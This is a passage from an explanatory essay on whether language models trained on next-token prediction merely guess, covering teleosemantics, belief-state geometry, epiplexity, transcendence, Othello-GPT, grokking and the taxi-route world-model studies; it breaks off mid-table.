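*In defense of stochastic parrots*, a blog post from February 2026, grants that later training has made models much more capable but holds that the fundamental process hasn't changed. It describes a model as consulting a "statistical word ledger" built up during training. The post calls this story overly simplistic, but the ledger is important to it. A model could take in text and give out probabilities without keeping a ledger, which is only one possible mechanism. A literal ledger would also fail for most long passages, for the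 same reason that counting does.

### Can the objective settle what a network's states are about?

A more sophisticated reply is that the training objective determines what the mechanism is *about*, even though it doesn't determine the mechanism itself. This reply comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories in which the content of an internal state depends on its history.

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. On a teleosemantic theory, a state in the frog's visual system may represent food because it helped the frog's ancestors to eat and survive. That history also determines what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, its visual system has misrepresented the pellet, because swallowing pellets isn't what kept its ancestors alive. In general terms, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*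 (2025), behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that reinforced it in the past.

Pre-training reinforces a network for giving a high probability to the token that comes next, so the network's states might be about text, however elaborate they are. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that states in pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also argues that it is difficult to identify a function in pre-training that involves the world, because the task is only to predict missing words.

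The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein disagree. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), they treat training as a form of artificial selection and argue that models build internal representations, for example of the position in a board game, because these help with prediction. The frog's visual system supports their case. It represents food, even though natural selection favoured reproduction, because it contributed to reproduction by helping the frog get food. By the same reasoning, a model's internal state could represent the board if it lowered the loss by tracking the board.

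The disagreement then depends on whether a state lowered the loss by tracking the world or by tracking what people write about it. What people write usually matches the world, but not always. If every book in the training data gave the same wrong height for a mountain, a network would lower its loss by learning the wrong height. A frog that made a comparable mistake about food would go hungry. In a board game, the record and the world can't differ in this way, because a complete record of the moves determines the position.

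This helps explain why Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are cautious about base models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they ask what could connect a model's internal states to things in the world. They argue that connecting a word to other words, or even to stored images, only links one representation to another. To be linked to the world, a state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have been kept because that information was useful.

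Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world write the text. For the second, they rely mainly on later training that rewards factual accuracy, because accuracy depends on the state of the world. In a blog post about the paper, they tentatively suggest that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly for things like board games. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that teleosemantics gained support because it explained organisms that had to find food and escape danger, whereas training a model to produce suitable language is a different kind of selection, in which any connection to the world comes from the human raters. If the raters all believed the wrong height for the mountain, they would reward the wrong answer.

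*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a well-known problem with theories of this kind. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact physical duplicate of a person that comes into existence by accident. Swampman behaves just like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on a strict teleosemantic theory its thoughts aren't about anything. Many people find this hard to believe, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed a theory that relaxes the evolutionary requirement. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained language model, the two networks would give the same answers for the same reasons, but on a strict theory only the trained one would have content.

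So even if teleosemantics is correct, it bears on only part of the guessing claim. A network whose states were only about text could still calculate square roots reliably, including ones that nobody had written down. Coelho Mollo and Millière also stress that content about the world would not be enough for understanding. One commenter on their post pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and few people would say that a controller understands anything. Conversely, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system may not need states directed at the world to understand.

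### Denials that no evidence could change

Some critics of the guessing claim complain that its defenders never say what would change their minds. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, develops this charge at length in *The Mimicry Trap*, which describes people who decide in advance that some kind of being can't be intelligent. When they see it do something that would normally count as intelligent, they reclassify what it did as imitation.

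Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published poetry. Eighteen prominent men in Boston examined her in 1772 and attested that she had written her poems. Even so, Thomas Jefferson wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, and adds that the comparison with AI concerns only the form of the argument, not the wrong done to her.

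To find out whether someone is reasoning this way about AI, Gilestro proposes asking them what a system would have to do before they accepted that it wasn't mimicking. A good answer describes a test that someone could run, that counts as evidence of intelligence when a human or an animal passes it, and that the person commits to before seeing the results.

Gilestro thinks the philosopher Luciano Floridi fails this test. Floridi holds that intelligence requires engaging with meaning and that language models process only the form of text, which together imply that language models aren't intelligent, whatever they do. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), by Floridi and colleagues, argues that models operate within a "quoted environment". A person can go from the sentence "snow is white" to looking at snow, but a model has only more sentences. No success by a model can count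 against this view if every success is treated as more processing of sentences.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents such a view as a finding about how models behave. But some denials are claims about what a word means, and experiments can't refute those, just as no discovery about a married man's habits could show that he is a bachelor. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), for instance, calls a world model "a representation without a practice" and argues that making it richer never brings it closer to meaning. On this view, meaning depends on what people do with language together, so finding a detailed world model inside a network wouldn't be evidence of meaning. One can still question whether this is a good account of meaning, or whether meaning in this sense affects what a model can do.

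Gilestro accepts that several sceptical positions escape the charge, including ones that appeal to a lack of grounding in perception and action, if their defenders specify what is missing and what would show that it was present. Gilestro's definition of intelligence also gives behaviour a large role, because it equates intelligence with achieving goals flexibly across many environments. The paper's strongest claims concern deployed systems with tools and memory, and very few concern base models. A claim that no evidence could refute may still be true, so the charge gives us a reason to stop treating the claim as an experimental result, but it isn't evidence that models are intelligent.

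### How far the objection reaches

The objection shows that "it is merely guessing" doesn't follow from "it was trained to predict the next token". A base model that only recombines phrases and one that works out its answers would both have been trained this way, so we can't use the training goal to determine which we have. The claim that the model is merely guessing needs some other support.

Several papers give other reasons to doubt that language models mean what they say. Bender and Koller base their argument on what text contains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) grants that models may develop representations that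 track the world, but notes that many theories of meaning also require bodily action or taking part in social life. The comparison with evolution doesn't answer these arguments, because none of them depends on the claim that a simple objective produces a simple mechanism.

The objection also doesn't show that any model understands what it writes. Someone who argued that a network must understand language because it predicts language well would also be inferring a mechanism from a score. They would need to explain what good prediction requires and show that a particular network meets that requirement by understanding rather than by some simpler method.

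## What does a network have to work out in order to predict well?

The training objective doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns, but it does limit what the network can ignore and still predict well. The better the predictions must be, the less it can ignore, so we start with the lowest loss that any predictor can reach.

### The lowest possible loss

Suppose again that after "She poured the tea into the", writers put "cup" 70% of the time, "pot" 20% and "sink" 10%. A network that gives those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.80. One that gives 50%, 30% and 20% averages 0.89. One that gives "cup" 98% and the other two 1% each averages 1.40, even though "cup" is the most common word.

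Write $Q$ for the probabilities with which the source produces each token $x$, and $P$ for the network's probabilities. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x Q(x)\ln P(x) \;=\; -\sum_x Q(x)\ln Q(x) \;+\; \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the source, which Shannon estimated for English. It depends only on the writers, so training can't change it. The second part is the divergence of the network from the source. It is zero when the network's probabilities match the source's and positive otherwise. For the three networks above, the entropy is 0.80, and the divergences are 0, 0.09 and 0.59.

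The best possible predictor therefore matches the source exactly, and even its average loss is 0.80 here. Nobody knows the entropy of all the text on the web, so developers can't tell from a large model's loss how close the model is to perfect.

Often the right probabilities depend on something the text hasn't stated. Suppose the tea sentence could come from a novel or from a book of household tips, and that novelists write "pot" 10% of the time here and tip writers 60%. If the earlier text makes a novel 80% likely, the best probability for "pot" is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. In general, with $s$ for the possible situations behind the text,

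$$Q(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_s Q(s\mid\text{context})\;Q(\text{next}\mid s,\text{context})$$

A perfect predictor has to output the number on the left side of the formula. It could do so without using the calculation on the right, but the formula suggests why predicting text might involve working out what produced it.

### The detective and the physics professor

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known informal version of this argument in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. According to Alan D. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to say the criminal's name, which is the next word to predict. Sutskever argued that getting better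 at predicting such words means understanding the text better. In his view, learning the statistics of text really well means learning "some representation of the process that produced the text".

Sutskever also mentioned colours. Networks that have never seen a picture can tell that red is more similar to orange than to blue, because information about the visible world slowly leaks into text. (Bender and Koller could reply that this is still a pattern among colour words.)

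*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* uses a physics professor instead of a detective. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. In the example, an online transcript records a student asking the professor a question. The professor thinks in silence, then answers. To predict the answer accurately, an AI would have to predict those silent thoughts, including how the professor understood the question and applied what they know. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if an AI can predict a physicist's new answer the first time it appears, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist.

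The word "if" matters there because real models don't predict perfectly, and the step from a perfect predictor to an imperfect one is the weakest part of both arguments. Sutskever didn't claim that they do. NVIDIA's report of the conversation, *AI Opener* (2023), quotes him as saying that the frontier was reliability.

Working out who committed the crime in a detective novel would barely lower a network's average loss. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has six suspects. A network with no idea who did it might give each name a probability of 1/6, for a loss of 1.79 at the token that names the culprit. A network that solved the case would avoid nearly all of that loss, but averaged over the novel, the reduction is only about 0.00002 per token. A network might also get part of this reduction without following any clues, by learning that the culprit is rarely the most obvious suspect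 and raising the probability of the right name to 1/3.

A defender of Sutskever's argument could reply that keeping track of motives and evidence helps predict many tokens in many kinds of text, so it could reduce the total loss over trillions of tokens considerably. That seems partly right. Training does push a network towards solving the case, but the push may be weak, and we can't infer from a particular network's low loss that it solved the case.

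### A source that a predictor can't see directly

To find out exactly what perfect prediction requires, it helps to have a source simple enough to write down in full. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe one that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. It has three hidden states, according to which of these it will emit next. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. The residual stream is the running list of activations that its layers read from and add to.)

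Someone who starts watching at a random moment sees only the bits, so they don't know which hidden state the source is in. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the bits they have seen. Before they see any bits, each state has a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the listener has heard "10". If the 1 was the fixed 1, then the 0 was the random bit and the fixed 0 comes next. If the 1 was the random bit, then the 0 was the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 comes next. These are the only two possibilities, and they are equally likely. If the listener has heard "01" instead, the bits must have been the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, so a random bit comes next.

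| Heard so far | Belief (fixed 0, fixed 1, random bit comes next) | Chance that the next bit is 0 | Chance that the bit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "10" | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| "01" | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

The next bit is equally uncertain in all three cases, but the bit after it isn't, so a predictor that remembered only "50/50" would lack information it needs one step later. After each new token, the listener multiplies the probability of every state by the chance that the state would emit that token, moves each result to the state that follows, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a 0 follows "10", only the first reading remains possible, and the listener knows that the fixed 1 comes next.

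Training on the next token alone can favour keeping information about the distant future, because two contexts that lead to different futures will eventually, after further tokens, give different probabilities for some next token. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries only its internal state forward. To predict as well as possible, it must keep in that state everything from the past that bears on the future. Shai and colleagues trace this result to an earlier theorem. The theorem doesn't straightforwardly apply to a transformer, which can look back at previous tokens and so could in principle work out the situation afresh each time. Shai and colleagues treated the presence of belief states in transformers as a hypothesis to test.

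The example also adds to Sutskever's version by showing that knowing the rule "0, 1, random" isn't enough to predict well. The listener must still work out where in the cycle the source is, which the source itself never has to do.

### Looking for belief states in trained networks

For the first test, Shai and colleagues used a source with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief about which state the source is in is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. When they plotted the belief for every possible context, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

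They trained a transformer on only the tokens, not the hidden states. Then they fitted a linear probe to turn the 64 activations at each position into a point in the triangle. The points reproduced the fractal. A probe with enough activations might be able to produce any shape, so they ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A probe fitted on 20% of the data worked on the other 80%. And when they shuffled which belief went with which context, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle.

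In that source, contexts that lead to different beliefs also have different next-token probabilities, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. The next test therefore used a source that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit.

Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of pairs of contexts. If the network represented beliefs, these distances should match the distances between beliefs. Otherwise, they might match the distances between next-token probabilities. The fit, measured by $R^2$ from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.95 for beliefs and 0.31 for next-token probabilities. They found this structure only when they combined activations from all the layers. The last layer only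 has to produce the next-token probabilities, so the network can drop the other distinctions before then.

This result counts against a simple reading of the premise that next-token training can teach only which tokens tend to follow which. In the stream of bits from this source, no two positions are correlated, so statistics about pairs of bits don't help predict it. But the evidence comes from probes, and Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network contains machinery for updating beliefs. Their sources also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, a full belief state would need more numbers than a network has room for, so a large model would have to compress it somehow.

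Later work has addressed some of these gaps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) looks at how a transformer could build up its beliefs. It interprets attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens, as moving points inside the triangle. It also notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

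*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the compression might work. A belief about every combination of ten yes-or-no facts takes 1,023 numbers, but if the facts are independent, the network can track each one separately with only ten. The researchers combined five hidden sources into a single stream of tokens, with a vocabulary of 433, and nothing in a token revealed that it had five parts. Tracking every combination of the sources would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately would take only 10. The network's activations settled into about 10 dimensions, even though it had room for more. When the researchers made the sources depend on each other, tracking them separately became less accurate. The networks still started out that way and only later added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

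Large language models are harder to study because nobody knows the true hidden states of natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for such shapes in large pretrained models. A group of internal features can form a triangle without representing any belief, for example if one responds to the beginning of a sentence, another to the middle and a third to the end. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. So the evidence that large models represent belief states in this way is much weaker than the evidence from small networks.

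### What a learner with limited computing power can pick up

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that a learner with limited computing power, such as a network, can learn something more complicated than the code that generated its training data, even if that code is only a few lines long and a perfect predictor could simply run it. Their measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), is meant to capture how much structure such a learner can extract from data.

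To define it, imagine sending someone a large dataset $X$ in as few bits as possible. You first send a program $P$ that assigns probabilities to data, then the data themselves in a code based on those probabilities. A longer program is worth sending only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. Now require the program to finish within a time limit $T$. The best choice is

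$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\text{ runs in time }T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity is $|P^{*}|$, the length of the best program. The expected length of the rest is the time-bounded entropy, which covers whatever still looks random to this learner. For coin flips, the program is very short and the rest is long. For "010101...", both are short. High epiplexity requires data with a lot of regularities that are worth writing down.

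Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the loss falls during training. Suppose a network trains on four batches of 1,000 tokens, and its loss on each batch, measured just before training on it, is 5, 3, 2.2 and 2 bits per token. If the final loss is 2, the excess is 3, 1, 0.2 and 0 bits per token, or 4,200 bits in total. This total is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. The area is zero for random data, because the curve is flat, and small for very simple data, because the curve drops at once.

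Finzi and colleagues describe this estimate as a heuristic. They also use a more rigorous method, in which they train a second network on text that the first one generates and add up the divergence between the two networks. The heuristic estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

One experiment tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to predict what a row would look like after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, and the networks learned it almost immediately. Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random, and they made no progress. Under rule 54, patterns travel along the row and collide, and the networks kept improving slowly. The three rules are equally short, but only rule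 54 had high epiplexity.

Conway's Game of Life, a similar system on a two-dimensional grid, shows where the extra structure comes from. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce blocks that stay put, shapes that blink, and "gliders" that move across the grid. Someone with enough time can predict the grid thousands of steps ahead by applying the rules repeatedly. Without that time, they would do better to learn how fast gliders move and what happens when they collide. Gliders don't appear in the rules, and a description of all these objects is much longer than the rules.

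Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence, but they tested the idea with rule 54. When computing power was limited, networks that had to predict the final row directly did best, and their epiplexity rose as that power increased. Above a certain threshold, a network that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the short rule. The networks with less computing power had learned more structure because they didn't have enough power to use the simple solution.

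Finzi and colleagues point out that a detective novelist can similarly choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, and so never has to solve the case. In an experiment with the same form, they gave networks part of a table of the chances that each of eight symbols follows another, and then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the complete table. The networks learned to use the part they were given and to estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the data never estimates anything.

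Epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, but not what kind. A very long list of common phrases would count as structure too. Finzi and colleagues found more structure in web text than in chess games or small images, though even there it was a tiny fraction of the total information. Someone who holds that language models merely guess could accept all of this and still say that the structure consists of facts about words. But they would have to concede that a network trained to match a source can learn something that isn't in the source's own rules.

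### Can a model become better than the people it learned from?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists pairs of prime numbers, with the product before each pair. The writer only had to multiply, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a paper after seeing what happened, while a predictor has to work out the results without seeing them. Yudkowsky didn't expect a language model to factor the products of large primes. He was answering the common argument that a model trained to imitate human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it, and his point was that no law limits a predictor to the writer's intelligence.

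*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, gives an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write careful case histories. In one, a patient who farms bats arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. A weak model might predict "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict such histories more and more accurately, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

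In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader replied that there was no reason to think existing types of network could ever predict that well, given realistic limits on their size and training data. Others objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human, since people also face prediction tasks of unlimited difficulty. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the post only to rebut the idea that a model trained on human text can't exceed human ability. That narrower argument works, because the loss can keep falling after a model predicts as well as a person would, but it doesn't establish how far any real network will get.

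What a model writes can also differ from what it can work out. A model that perfectly predicts weak chess players has to give their blunders the right probability, so a program that samples from its predictions will blunder as often as they do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. If each expert is equally likely to have produced any given example, a model that matches the data exactly performs at the experts' average, which can't be better than the best of them.

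But a lower temperature can change this. Suppose that in some position, players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise pick one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. Sampling from a perfect imitation of them also finds the best move 40% of the time, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely move, finds it every time. In effect, greedy decoding takes a vote among the players, and the best move wins because their mistakes are split among different moves. If they all made the same blunder the other 60% of the time, greedy decoding would always pick that blunder.

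Zhang and colleagues trained models on records of chess games between players up to a set rating, without giving the models the rules. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass them, probably because stronger players' moves vary less, so there is less to gain from choosing the majority's move. The models improved mainly by playing much better in a small number of positions. The researchers stress that the models were removing errors, and that the result is not evidence that they can find solutions beyond a human expert.

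*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether other routes exist. The study used a large set of invented facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of them. When 100 experts each got 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes, a model trained on their writing got more than 80% right with greedy decoding. Models could also do well when experts shared misconceptions, if each expert wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts.

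Combining knowledge was harder. Suppose one expert knows where someone was born and another knows the capital of that country. No single expert can say what the capital of the person's birthplace is. On questions like this, a model that had to answer directly was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as choosing the most common answer of the right type. If it could write out the intermediate step, it was right more than 60% of the time. This goes beyond what any of its sources knew, though every piece of the answer was in the data. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. (Both studies concern imitation. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer whether or not any human would have given it, so these results don't set a limit for models that have had it.)

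### Different mechanisms with the same loss

The theory specifies which differences between contexts a perfect predictor must take into account, but not how to compute or store them. In the experiment with two random bits and a third that depends on them, the trained transformer represented beliefs in a form that a linear probe could read. Shai and colleagues report that a transformer with hand-chosen weights also predicted this source perfectly, but a linear probe could not read its beliefs. The two designs have the same lowest possible loss. A network that tracks five independent sources separately, in 10 dimensions, can also predict exactly as well as one that uses all 242. Shai and colleagues had to look at the activations to find out which representation their networks used.

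A lookup table could also match them. If contexts are never longer than ten bits, there are only 1,024 contexts of full length, and a table could list the right probabilities for each. Ordinary text has far too many possible contexts for such a table, but a mixture of shorter tables and rough rules might still predict it quite well.

The source also cannot be fully recovered from its output. A machine with six hidden states that runs through "0, 1, random" twice before returning to its starting point produces the same stream as the one with three. Infinitely many such machines do, and no amount of prediction could tell them apart. So Sutskever's claim that a network learns a representation of the process that produced the text can only apply to the features of that process that affect the text.

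Imperfect predictors can differ even more in what they learn. Finzi and colleagues note that two models trained on different texts can have the same loss and still differ greatly in how well they handle new tasks, because the loss measures what remains unpredictable, not the structure a model has learned. The same can happen with a single text. One network might lower its loss on the 100,000-token novel by 0.00002 per token by solving the murder, while another might achieve the same reduction without identifying the murderer, by predicting commas slightly better.

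## What do small networks trained only to predict turn out to learn?

The belief-state experiments compared what a network learned with a source the researchers understood completely. Other experiments have done the same with richer sources, such as a board game, a type of sum and a street map.

### Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. These changes affect which moves are legal next, but a written record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs.

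In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million of these records. The moves were legal but otherwise random, so there was no strategy to learn. The network had one token for each of the 60 squares that players can choose, and nothing in its input indicated that the squares form a grid. In games it had not been trained on, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

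To test whether the network was replaying stored games, the researchers trained another one after removing every game that opened on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%. This rules out replaying whole games, but the network could still be relying on rules of thumb about which squares tend to follow which.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The extra layer might have worked out part of the board itself, but the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the much lower error on Othello-GPT must have come from what the network had learned.

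The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board, counting both legal moves left out and illegal moves included. After the intervention, the average was 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06. A network that had only learned common sequences of moves would have had no basis for predicting the legal moves on these boards.

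Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board more simply than it had seemed to. It encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. The researchers could change a disc in this representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

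But the network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game there are few empty squares, and a larger share of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut that doesn't depend on the board. It seems to use the board as well, because changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected.

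Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and very similar board features across the models. *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) describes a related navigation experiment, in which a "blindfolded" network received only the first layout of a simulated environment, an instruction and a list of actions. Probes could still recover the later layouts.

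In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two versions of Othello with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The changes to the activations that altered the network's representation of a disc in standard Othello worked nearly as well in the variants. The middle layers also contained a signal for which game was being played, and changing it switched the rules that the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

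Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The network's representations of the two games at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random representations rotated in the same way. This shows that the shared structure isn't tied to particular tokens. The result alone doesn't prove that the structure is a board, because scrambling the names leaves all the other statistics of the game unchanged.

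### Adding on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, but the clock can have any number of hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 30 makes 17. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

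The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

The researchers then worked out from the weights how the network was adding. It turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock, and combines the angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

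$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number that sets how far the hand moves for each hour. The score for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a weighted sum of

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

over five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, all five cosines are 1. A single value of $k$ wouldn't separate the answers very well. For 100 + 30, using only $k = 14$, the wrong answer 25 gets 0.998, almost as much as the 1 for the right answer. With all five weighted equally, 25 gets 1.40 and 17 gets 5.

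To test this explanation, the researchers removed the parts of the activations that carry these sines and cosines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability. When they instead kept only these five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70%. We rarely have such complete evidence about how a network works.

The network had started to build this method long before the jump. It mostly memorised during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method gradually took over on the training pairs, though the loss on both sets of pairs stayed roughly flat. Then the memorised answers faded and accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply.

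However, the network wasn't trained only to predict, because the researchers also used weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favoured it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks didn't switch to that method. With much more training data, the networks improved on seen and unseen pairs together, without the delay.

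Networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for solving this problem, according to earlier work described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The trigonometric method also appears outside language models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it, along with the same late jump, in a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

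Researchers can also miss a method by looking for it in the wrong form, as happened with black and white discs in Othello. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found a confusing mixture of all the frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the network turns multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power of one fixed number. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Once the analysis accounts for this, only a few frequencies matter, as with addition.

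### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and then a direction at every intersection, such as "north" or "east". One network trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

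All three networks gave valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time for places they hadn't seen paired in training, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes could also read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. These results might seem to show that the networks had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to explain why predicting legal moves can be weak evidence that a network has learned the game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. The researchers prove that a network has recovered the rules if its next-token predictions always allow exactly the legal moves. But a network that is almost always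 right may have learned nothing about the state of the game.

They therefore designed two tests of longer continuations. In the compression test, two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so the network should allow the same onward routes after both. In the distinction test, two routes lead to different situations, and the network should allow the onward routes that are possible in one but not in the other. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 for compression and found only 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished two situations. The random-walk network found all of these but scored only 0.50 for compression.

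The researchers also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They started with the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't be explained without one. Even the random-walk network's map had flyovers across other streets, and roads labelled north-west that ran east. Occasional slips don't explain these streets, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

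An incoherent map can make a network worse at handling detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. But an incoherent map doesn't always have this effect. The random-walk network's map was also incoherent, yet 97% of its routes were valid even when half of the turns were replaced.

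The same tests gave very different results for two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on games from human championships.

| Network | Top prediction is legal | Compression score | Games or routes still valid with 10% random detours |
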